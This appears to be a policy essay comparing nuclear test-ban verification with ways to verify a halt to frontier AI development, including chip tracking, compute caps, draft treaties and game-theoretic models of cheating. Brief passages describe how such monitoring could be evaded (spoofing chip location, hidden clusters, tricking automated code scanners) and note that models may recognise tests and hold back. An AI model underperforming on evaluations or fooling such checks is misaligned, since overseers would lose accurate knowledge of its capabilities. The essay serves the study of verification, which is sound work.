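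The treaty organisation in Vienna runs a monitoring system that will have 337 facilities when complete. These include 170 seismic stations, coincidentally the number of posts the Geneva scientists recommended in 1958. Sixty stations detect low-frequency sound in the air and eleven detect sound in the oceans. Eighty more sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, and sixteen laboratories analyse the samples. Seismic stations can locate an event within hours, but only radioactive traces can prove that it was nuclear, and they may never escape from the ground.

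The monitoring network has detected all six nuclear tests by North Korea, the only country to have tested in this century. The first, in October 2006, was below a kiloton and took place when the network was far from complete. More than twenty seismic stations recorded it, and two weeks later a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon. The seismic evidence for the 2009 test was clear, but no station found any radioactive trace. In 2013 a Japanese station detected xenon 55 days after the explosion. The last and largest test, in September 2017, had a magnitude of about 6.1. North Korea announced every test and used a single site, so these detections do little to show whether the network would catch a country trying to hide a very small explosion.

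For that case the treaty provides on-site inspections. If 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agree, inspectors may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. But inspections can begin only after the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors in the 1990s. Several governments wanted to ensure that India, Pakistan and Israel would be bound. India refused to sign and blocked agreement at the disarmament conference in Geneva. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September 1996. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) notes that this was an unusual way to finish such negotiations.

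Any of the 44 states can block the treaty by not ratifying it, and nine are doing so. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, when opponents argued that other countries would cheat undetected and that the ban would hinder improvements to American weapons. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position. It remains a signatory, and its experts still take part in the treaty organisation's exercises.

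### Testing and the treaty since October 2025

In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' programmes. His meaning was unclear because the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and some people thought he meant missile tests (Lewis and Stein, 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). The energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon denied that the United States planned nuclear explosions. By 24 September 2026 there had been none, and Trump had not repeated the claim (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*).

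Trump also accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny, as Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. The most specific charge is that China set off a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Data from the monitoring system and other civilian networks are inconclusive. The instruments may be unable to tell a tiny nuclear explosion from a chemical one or a small earthquake. An inspection might have settled the matter, but nobody can order one.

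Officials have looked for ways around this problem. The United States blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to imitate a muffled nuclear test and improve its ability to detect one (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). Muffling, which Latter proposed in 1959, still makes tests harder to detect. In October, American and Chinese officials were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns*). Campaigners had suggested voluntary checks at former test sites as early as 2005, but some governments called the idea premature at the time.

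As of late 2026, the treaty has 188 signatories and 179 ratifications but is still not in force. In November, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an inspection in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). They cannot carry out a real one until the treaty enters into force. The monitoring system is also short of money, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026). Still, no country has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 2017.

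### How far checking explains what governments banned

The four agreements mostly fit the idea that governments ban what they can check. The clearest evidence is how quickly governments accepted each treaty. The US Senate approved the 1963 treaty, which outsiders could monitor, seven weeks after it was signed. It took 16 years to approve the 1974 limit, which outsiders could monitor only roughly, and it has never approved the 1996 ban, which extends to explosions that remote instruments can miss. Governments can evidently sign a ban they cannot fully check, but opponents can then use that weakness to argue against it for decades.

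The ability to check compliance was still only part of the explanation. McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, argued that the United States would run a greater risk without a comprehensive ban than with an imperfect one. The Joint Chiefs had the same uncertain seismology but reached the opposite view, because they disagreed with him about how much a few undetected tests would matter. McNamara thought the United States was far enough ahead to tolerate them, as it later tolerated uncertainty about Soviet biological weapons.

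Informal restraint on nuclear testing has worked better than its reputation after 1961 suggests. Russia has not tested since the Soviet Union's last explosion in 1990, and the United States has not tested since 1992, although the comprehensive treaty has never fully bound either country. Their restraint has outlasted New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, which expired in February 2026. It has probably lasted because neither country needs tests as much as it did in 1961. The United States has carried out more than a thousand and would gain little by letting others catch up. During the moratorium that began in 1958, by contrast, both sides had new designs waiting to be tested. When the Soviet Union decided to resume testing in 1961, the world had four days' notice, counting from the warning to aircraft.

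The treaty's 150-kiloton limit was less precise than it looked, and the two governments that had agreed to it spent years arguing over whether particular explosions had exceeded it. Measuring yield with cables placed beside the bomb settled the question better than any refinement of the limit. A compute threshold, the nearest AI counterpart, would also need an agreed way of measuring compute.

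## How a halt to AI development could be verified

Inspectors must find the chips used for a training run before they can measure it. Chips are the easiest part of AI development to find. It is harder to determine how large a training run was, and harder still to determine what a computation was for. Outsiders have the least evidence about what researchers are working on and what a finished model can do.

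### Finding the chips

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) identifies computing power as one of the most promising things to check, partly because frontier developers cannot do without it. The usual unit of comparison is the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Each one draws about 700 watts, so a data centre with 100,000 of them needs about 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect its power lines and waste heat. Sales records can help identify smaller sites because few companies make the chips. TSMC of Taiwan produces around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the machines that print them.

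The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach that limit, and by when the institute expects governments to have found every cluster of each size.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | All such clusters found by |
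|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

On this schedule, the search for smaller clusters would end at about the time a hidden one could first break the limit. The largest clusters could break it sooner, but intelligence agencies probably know where those are. The schedule looks optimistic for the smallest clusters. The institute itself is unsure how easily anyone could find a cluster of 1,000 chips, and expects the search to become quite difficult below 100.

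Smuggling adds to the problem. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Huawei has become China's leading source of compute, so Nvidia's sales records cover less of it than they used to. American inspectors would have to rely on Chinese companies' records for the compute that Nvidia's don't cover.

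Inspectors must then keep track of the chips they have found. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method that needs no new technology, in which inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Alternatively, a chip could prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world, since a quick answer means that the chip must be near the server that sent the signal. However, a cheat who extracted the secret key that identifies the chip could make it appear to be somewhere else.

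### Measuring a training run

Under the main proposal for measuring training runs, the operator of a data centre declares every job, and inspectors repeat a sample of the jobs to check the declarations. The operator then has to show that any unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

The lower the limit, the more of its chips' time an operator must account for to show that it has not done a forbidden training run. The institute assumes that an H100 in realistic use performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours. That is 3.9 per cent of the 7.2 million chip-hours available to a data centre with 10,000 chips in a thirty-day month, so the operator must account for more than 96 per cent of its chips' time. An operator with 100,000 chips must account for 99.6 per cent. If the limit were 10²⁵ operations, as in Sanders and Casar's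 bill, the smaller operator would need to account for only about 61 per cent. A high limit is easier to check, as it was with underground nuclear tests, but it permits more powerful models.

A training run can also span several sites. Engineers usually train a model in one place because the chips must constantly exchange corrections to it, but methods for training over slower connections are improving. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run. This is one reason they prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings.

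Better algorithms weaken any compute threshold and shrink the clusters that inspectors have to find. The institute assumes that compute requirements fall threefold each year. After two and a half years at that rate, one chip could do what takes sixteen today, and inspectors would have to look for single chips. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute requirements about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

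### Telling what the chips are doing

Most proposals for a halt would let companies keep selling the models they already have, so inspectors would have to distinguish training a model from running one (inference). Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links inside the group and very slow ones to everything else. It could still send text to customers, but it could not exchange data fast enough to join a larger training run. The distinction between training and inference is becoming less sharp, however, because reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model and scoring its attempts.

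Engineers are also building devices that would let an operator prove specific claims. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, gives three examples: that certain chips are only running models, that a company's researchers are using a particular model that has passed agreed tests, and that a training run is following agreed code and data. A waiting period like Amodei's would need something close to the second. Amodo is testing a system that taps the network traffic of a rack of Nvidia chips and recomputes some of their work. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such devices and publishes the results, including the failures. Both companies benefit from optimism about the technology, so the published failures will be useful evidence.

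The tools for verifying a halt are not ready. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues think that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre, checked by all sides, where inspectors could rerun jobs without exposing the data. IFP, a Washington think tank, has recommended building a fully verifiable data centre and offering prizes for verification technology.

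Even perfect tools of this kind would prove only that chips are running an approved model, not what the model is working on. The draft treaty concentrates on training because, in August 2025, the institute did not think existing models could do much to advance superintelligence just by running. If Amodei is right that AI now speeds up its own development, that judgement is out of date, and inspectors would also have to check whether permitted models were doing AI research. Software could scan what the models read and write, but users might disguise the work, and the scanning would have to cover nearly all AI chips because inference needs relatively few of them.

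Inspection also puts secrets at risk, as Khrushchev feared when he limited nuclear inspections. Data centres hold unreleased models, customers' files and sometimes military work. Amodo proposes that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check, while the operator keeps everything else private. But Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both Washington and Beijing trust "a tall order", and they doubt that the security features in existing chips would withstand a well-resourced state.

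### Watching researchers

Because better methods can make up for missing chips, some proposals would restrict research as well. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher (2026), who co-wrote the draft treaty, lists 28 possible ways for governments to check such a restriction. He explains that early experiments leave little trace. About half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, and he knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored.

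Researchers need more chips in the later stages of developing a method, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale. Inspectors could therefore review the code of every training run on monitored chips for methods that were unknown before the restrictions. A secret team could still invent a new method, but it could not use the world's largest clusters to exploit it.

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective sources of information about secret projects. He suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For companies that declare themselves, he prefers automatic checks, in which an AI system reads the code and experiment logs and alerts a human inspector only when it finds something suspicious.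 Inspectors would need to make sure that nobody had tricked the system or hidden code from it.

Scher rates other signals lower. Signed statements from employees are cheap but would not stop a competent cheater. Polygraphs are unproven for screening people, though a weak result could prompt an investigation. An unexplained jump in a model's ability might reveal forbidden research, but he treats it only as a reason to look further. His ranking rests on informal judgement, not trials, and he is uncertain how easy verification would be.

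The number of people to watch is small, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Scher guesses that a legal prohibition alone would cut research effort to 1–10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. Watching people will become less useful as AI systems take over the research, because a secret project would then need only chips and a capable model. He considers hidden data centres the hardest problem. He also warns that governments could use the same methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

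### Testing a finished model

A government that wants to test another country's model must make sure it is testing the one in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test inside a sealed part of a chip, where software could confirm that the models match without revealing the model to the testers. A basic form of this may soon be possible.

Testing is a bigger difficulty. A good score is evidence that a model has an ability, but a bad score may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly or that it recognised the test and held back. Scher notes that models are increasingly aware of being tested, and that nobody can yet reliably estimate the upper limit of what a model can do. Testers can also only examine models they know about. Inspectors can therefore be confident that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but much less confident that none has.

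### The institute's draft treaty

The institute built its treaty around what is easiest to count. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run it by consensus, and a technical body would carry out the checks.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer reports it in advance and submits the code and data; American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it |
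| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, unless the technical body grants an exemption, for example for medical technology |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Forbidden above 10²³ |

These limits are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train DeepSeek-V3, and the treaty would ban runs of that size. The institute set the limits low to leave a margin for better algorithms, and it admits that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. Runs in the middle band could use only techniques from an approved list, and inspectors could pause them if the model behaved worryingly. Chips can work faster by using less precise numbers, so inspectors would count either the operations as performed or their equivalent in a standard format, whichever is higher.

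Members would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than sixteen H100s (sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025) into declared sites. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Members would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Under the institute's own search schedule, governments would take two years to find the smallest clusters, so some members would probably miss the 120-day deadline without knowing it. Inspectors would also follow newly made chips from the factory to a declared site. If they could not establish what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

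The research rules cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would classify each kind of research as prohibited or only monitored. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Each member would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers or work as auditors inside high-risk organisations.

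A member that suspected another of cheating could request an inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. No country would face more than twenty such inspections a year. That limit is twice the most that Washington was asking of Moscow in early 1963, when, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), the number of inspections was all that separated the two sides on a nuclear test ban. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The two countries that matter most would therefore depend on their own intelligence services to monitor each other, which the draft expressly allows.

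The treaty also creates a secrecy problem for countries other than the United States and China, because the technical body must pass all the information it receives to those two governments. A French or Japanese developer seeking approval for a medium-sized run would have to assume that both governments could study its code.

Countries outside the treaty would find it hard to obtain AI chips, because members would normally refuse to sell them chips or chipmaking machinery. If any country, member or not, appeared to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, then sabotage its computers or seize its chips, and as a last resort attack its data centres. A state that used force would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The threat of force might deter a small state, but it is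 much less believable against China or the United States, which both have nuclear weapons and are the countries most able to build superintelligence.

Withdrawal would take 12 months, during which the departing country would have to give up or disable its large clusters. It would remain exposed to attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. Members could agree on stronger guarantees, such as switches that let each side disable the other's chips.

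The institute doesn't expect governments to accept all this at once and sketches a gradual path, which it calls hypothetical:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential reports each year and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test the methods for checking them.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
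5. Researchers work on controlling superintelligence and on its social effects.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

Researchers have started laying the groundwork for verification. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined what the two countries could check together and what they could learn from past cooperation. The institute judged its proposal technically sufficient for the AI of late 2025, but warned that advances in AI could undermine it. The growing role of AI in AI research is one such advance.

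### Plan A and the hidden chips

Verification would be harder under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, because AI development would continue. In its scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI abilities, and pause in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts. AI systems at that level help solve the problem of controlling stronger ones, and development resumes in 2040. Inspectors would mostly count operations under the institute's treaty, but under Plan A they would also have to judge whether each model was below the ceiling.

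Under Plan A, both countries would move their chips into audited data centres called "whitesites", which the other side's inspectors could enter. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop and that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised a podcast about the plan, report that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that monitoring would cost at most 1 per cent of each new data centre's price.

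The plan assumes that China would hide as many chips as it could, and estimates that a secret project would still need more than a decade to build superintelligence. It gives the project the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, when the world has about 200 million and uses half of them for AI research, so the open projects would have 200 times as much research compute. Gan's model of a pause, in which quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, gives a rough check on the estimate. The secret project would be slower by a factor of the square root of 200, so it would need about 14 years to do what the open projects do in one.

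One reader found this baffling, because the same forecast has superintelligence arriving in 2031 if nobody slows down, only a year after the restrictions take full effect. The reader asked why a secret project would need more than ten years to do one year's work. Plan A would also require companies to publish their research, which the secret project could use. The authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress, and that the plan's preference for compute over algorithms would limit the leaks.

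The difference in compute answers the reader's first point well, but the second is more damaging. If published methods covered three quarters of the remaining work, the 14 years would shrink to three and a half. A project with five million hidden chips would need about four and a half years. An estimated 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in two years, which suggests that 500,000 is a realistic assumption but doesn't establish an upper limit. The paper also predicts that better lie detectors and monitoring technology will make both sides confident by 2040 that no secret project exists. That may happen, but it would not help much against a project that succeeded in 2034.

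In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, another reader argued for restricting the spread of new methods, as governments have done with military radar. A co-author of the plan replied that this would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, though he was open to stricter rules if there were enough political support. Publishing methods lets each side see what the other's companies know, but it also makes those methods available to secret projects. An agreement that bans the research avoids helping secret projects in this way but has to deal with the problems Scher describes.

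In a July critique, the website Algorism calls Plan A the strongest proposal yet for slowing the AI race but argues that its weakest point is conduct rather than technology. The warning is fair, because inspectors can report that chips are missing but cannot make a government act on the report.

### What inspectors must see under each instrument

The checks inspectors need to make depend mainly on which activities stop. A moratorium and a ban with the same scope need nearly the same checks, although members of a moratorium should also watch for preparations to resume, as the Americans failed to do in 1961. The table compares a total halt, in which AI data centres shut down, with three narrower measures.

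| | At known data centres | Elsewhere | Could it work now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total halt | Whether the chips are off | Hidden chips, including small clusters used for research | Yes at known sites, with inspectors, cameras and power readings |
| Compute cap | How many operations each run has used, across all sites | Enough hidden chips to exceed the cap | Partly, with intrusive inspection |
| Capability trigger | What every strong model can do, including unreleased ones | Models that nobody has declared | No, because a bad test score proves little |
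| Speed limit | Which model did what work, and when | AI research on hidden chips | Only with evaluators inside each company |

Shutting down data centres is the easiest measure to check, but also the most disruptive. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting them down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen while the pause on training continued. David says he is not an expert, but his conclusion follows from the present state of the technology. Those tools would be very valuable to a government that wanted to stop frontier training without cutting off a billion users.

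How hard a compute cap is to verify depends on where governments set it. Under a cap of 10²⁴ operations, a large data centre would have to account for almost all its computing. A cap of 10²⁶ is easier to verify because 10,000 chips would need nearly four months to reach it. But as algorithms improve, the higher cap would become dangerous sooner, and governments would then have to both lower it and tighten the checks to restore the safety margin.

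Verifying a speed limit or a capability trigger requires information from inside the company. Embedded evaluators could detect most breaches of a waiting period from the company's own records. A capability trigger is harder to check even with that access, because the company and its evaluators may both be wrong about what a model can do. Companies chose capability triggers for their own safety policies, where they do their own testing, but of the four instruments, these would be the hardest for two governments that distrust each other to use.

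## Defection: when cheating pays more than stopping

Inspection can deter cheating without catching every cheat. How good the inspectors must be depends on what a government would gain from a secret advance, what it would lose if its rival found out, and how long the rival would have to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assigns numbers to all three. Gan considers a leading country and a follower six months behind, close to Finke's estimate for Chinese developers, and examines how long the two could keep an agreement to pause.

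### The prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep it than if both break it. In Gan's version, each government either pauses its research on stronger AI or secretly continues. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
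|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If the follower pauses, the leader's payoff is 3.2 from advancing and 2.5 from pausing. If the follower advances, the leader's payoff is 1.0 from advancing and 0.6 from pausing. The leader does better by advancing either way, and the follower faces the same choice, so without monitoring both countries advance and get 1.0 each.

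In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made much the same argument: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The remark appears in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which argues for talks and was published by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Bessent's argument holds if nobody monitors the pause.

Gan calculates each country's payoff by multiplying the chance of avoiding catastrophe by the value of the outcome to that country. Surviving is worth 1 unit, and controlling the strategic power of AI is worth 4, which the two countries split equally unless only one advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Gan then subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff for developing AI or 0.2 for pausing.

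- **Both pause:** 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- **Secret advance:** 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- **Both race:** 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- **Waiting while the rival advances:** 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

### How much monitoring is enough

Suppose monitors discover a secret advance at an average rate of m times a month, and the response window is w months. The chance that they discover nothing in that time is e^(−mw). If they discover the advance in time, the other country restarts, both race, and the cheat gets 1.0. Otherwise the cheat gets 3.2. Cheating does not pay if

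3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

This simplifies to e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, so mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The monitoring rate must therefore be at least 0.383/w.

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m. A country will join only if cooperating still beats racing after this reduction, so 2.5 − 27m ≥ 1.0, and m can be at most 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if 0.383/w ≤ 0.0556, which requires a response window of at least 6.89 months. With a shorter window, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating would leave each country worse off than racing.

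At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so a rate of 0.0319 discoveries a month is enough to deter a calculating government. At that rate monitors would take 31 months on average to discover a secret project, and would have only a 32 per cent chance of doing so in time. That chance is enough because the government loses 1.5 if its attempt fails and gains only 0.7 if it succeeds.

It also means that a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even if both countries spent the most they were willing to spend, a cheating government would still succeed about half the time under Gan's formula. To cut that chance to one in ten, each country would have to spend about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Few defence ministries would be comfortable with an agreement that depends so heavily on the rival making the same calculation.

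### Why the agreement weakens with time

During the pause, both countries stop building stronger models, but their compute keeps doubling every six months, as in Gan's earlier model of a single laboratory. A secret project that starts later in the pause therefore has more compute and takes less time to reach the leader's frozen capability level, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

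| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Discoveries a month needed to deter it | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, when cooperating is worth exactly as much as racing. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but neither country would choose to pay for it.

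If compute doubled every three months, cooperation would last only to month 10.9. If neither compute nor research methods advanced, cooperation could last indefinitely. This strengthens Forethought's case for freezing hardware during a slowdown.

The price of monitoring matters just as much. At half the price, cooperation lasts until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, after which the scheduled restart would come before a cheating country could catch up. At double the price, the countries would need a window of 13.79 months, which they lack even on the first day, so they never reach an agreement. A rise of about 74 per cent is enough to prevent one. Slow responses also end cooperation sooner. If the leader needs one month to restart its research, cooperation ends at month 14.8, and if it needs two, at month 10.9.

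Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up, not the secrets that inspectors might learn. Khrushchev worried far more about those secrets than about the expense. A government that shared his fear could easily put the total burden of monitoring above the level at which agreement becomes impossible.

Negotiators could gain time by adding safety research to the terms. If both countries had to do as much of it as the leader, and inspectors checked that they did, cooperation would become safer and worth more. In the example, cooperation would then last until month 25.5.

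### Stopping alone

The leader could also pause without an agreement. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, because it makes much of its progress by learning from the leader, which he calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it and has to close the last of the gap with its own research.

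If u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops, and both countries had been moving at the same steady speed, then

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u.

When u is 4, the ratio is almost exactly 2. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would catch up in a time equal to the lead.

However, the 12 months are an input to the model. Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and used them to calculate that diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. The model shows how a pause could produce twice the lead, but it is not evidence that one would.

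He also simulates the chance of a global catastrophe, which depends on what happens when one country reaches the top of his scale, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under his main rule, the danger from both countries then ends, perhaps because the first can defend against the other's AI. Under the alternative, the second country remains dangerous until it reaches that level too.

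| | First arrival ends the danger | Danger lasts until both arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

Under the first rule, a two-year joint pause removes most of the danger. Under the second, catastrophe remains very likely after the same pause, because the follower resumes with weaker safety research and continues to the end. The model provides no basis for choosing between the rules, and Gan describes his main rule as a substantive assumption.

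Pausing alone looks surprisingly good under the first rule. The chance of catastrophe is 29 per cent if the leader pauses alone for 12 months, compared with 27 per cent after a joint pause of the same length. But the 29 per cent figure assumes that the leader spends the time on safety research. If it gives all its computing power to customers instead, the risk is 71 per cent. Pausing alone also uses up the leader's whole lead by the end of the year, whereas a joint pause can continue.

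Slowing down alone can be worse than racing. Gan tests a delay similar to Amodei's waiting period, in which researchers must use a model some months old. Under the first rule, the delay cuts the danger from the leader's own AI from 75 to 68 per cent but raises the global danger from 80 to 87, because it slows the leader most in the late, dangerous stage and lets the follower catch up. Under the second rule, the delay makes little difference, at 97 per cent against 99. A steady limit does better under both rules. If the leader puts 5 per cent of its compute into stronger models and 25 per cent into safety throughout, the global danger falls to 41 per cent under the first rule and 86 under the second.

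A single company has much less room to pause than a country, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, accepts that one laboratory could pause immediately, but argues that this "accomplishes much less" than a coordinated pause because it would put a different company in front without starting the wider deliberation that the world needs. The report adds that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", since whoever continues could inherit the lead.

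A company still has good reasons to stop alone. It needs nobody's consent, and a short stop does it little harm, as OpenAI's 11-day stop in September showed. Stopping may also influence rivals. Helen Toner, who heads a research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, argues in a remark quoted by the Center for American Progress that the United States could sway China by honestly showing what it has observed and what it is doing about it. Gan's model cannot capture this effect because it assumes that governments already know each other's payoffs. These arguments favour short solitary pauses that companies devote to safety. A long one makes sense only for a developer prepared to lose its lead.

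### Testing the assumptions

Gan writes that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control. He also chose the monitoring price, the chances of catastrophe in the game and the leader's own 12-month window. Changing one input at a time greatly shifts the point at which cooperation ends.

| Change to the main example | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
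| AI takes 36 months, not 18, to cross his scale | Month 19.1 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not 50% | Month 10.8 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's progress, not 81% | Month 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | Month 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | Never |

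Rivals that are more evenly matched have less time to respond to cheating, so they need better monitoring. If Chinese developers closed the remaining gap in compute, an agreement would become harder to keep just as Beijing gained the standing to negotiate as an equal.

Whether there is a dilemma depends on how much governments value control. With Gan's other figures, cheating beats cooperating only if control is worth more than twice as much as all the other benefits of surviving. Gan assumes it is worth four times as much. At exactly twice, a secret advance and a joint pause are both worth 1.6, so no government has a reason to cheat.

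The temptation also disappears if governments think advancing alone is dangerous enough. If the chance that it ends in catastrophe were 34 per cent instead of 20, a government would do no better by advancing alone than by pausing. An essay published by the Future of Life Institute similarly argues that an arms race with China makes sense only if somebody can win it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that the popular account of the race may misrepresent China's priorities. If so, Beijing is less tempted than in the example, though Washington would still have to believe that.

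When Gan puts his own simulated risks into the game, the result gets worse. A race then carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, so it is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2, while waiting is worth at least zero. The leader would rather let cheating go unpunished than restart the race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating. By month 6.1, safety research has lowered the risk of a race enough to make the threat of restarting it believable, but cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk, cooperation is worth so little that it ends almost at once.

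An agreement enforced only by the threat to resume racing therefore works in a middle range, where governments fear a race but would still join one. The 18.9-month figure applies to that range and is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

The example may overstate the danger in one respect. A follower that cheats from the first day of the 36-month pause overtakes the leader's frozen models, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top level first, at month 39.6. Cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a cyberattack. If only finishing first matters, the leader is the country to monitor.

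### What the parties have promised

In its June report, Anthropic argued for having the option of a pause and expected to join one if other developers near the frontier verifiably paused too. It named no trigger, release condition or judge, although it said a credible pause needs all three.

Analysts at China's Fudan University were sceptical. Their *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public three days before publishing the report, and released two new models five days after it. It also argued that a halt probably could not be verified, since companies can train models inside private data centres and thousands of smaller groups work on AI. The smaller groups are less of a problem than this suggests, because few of them have the chips to train a frontier model.

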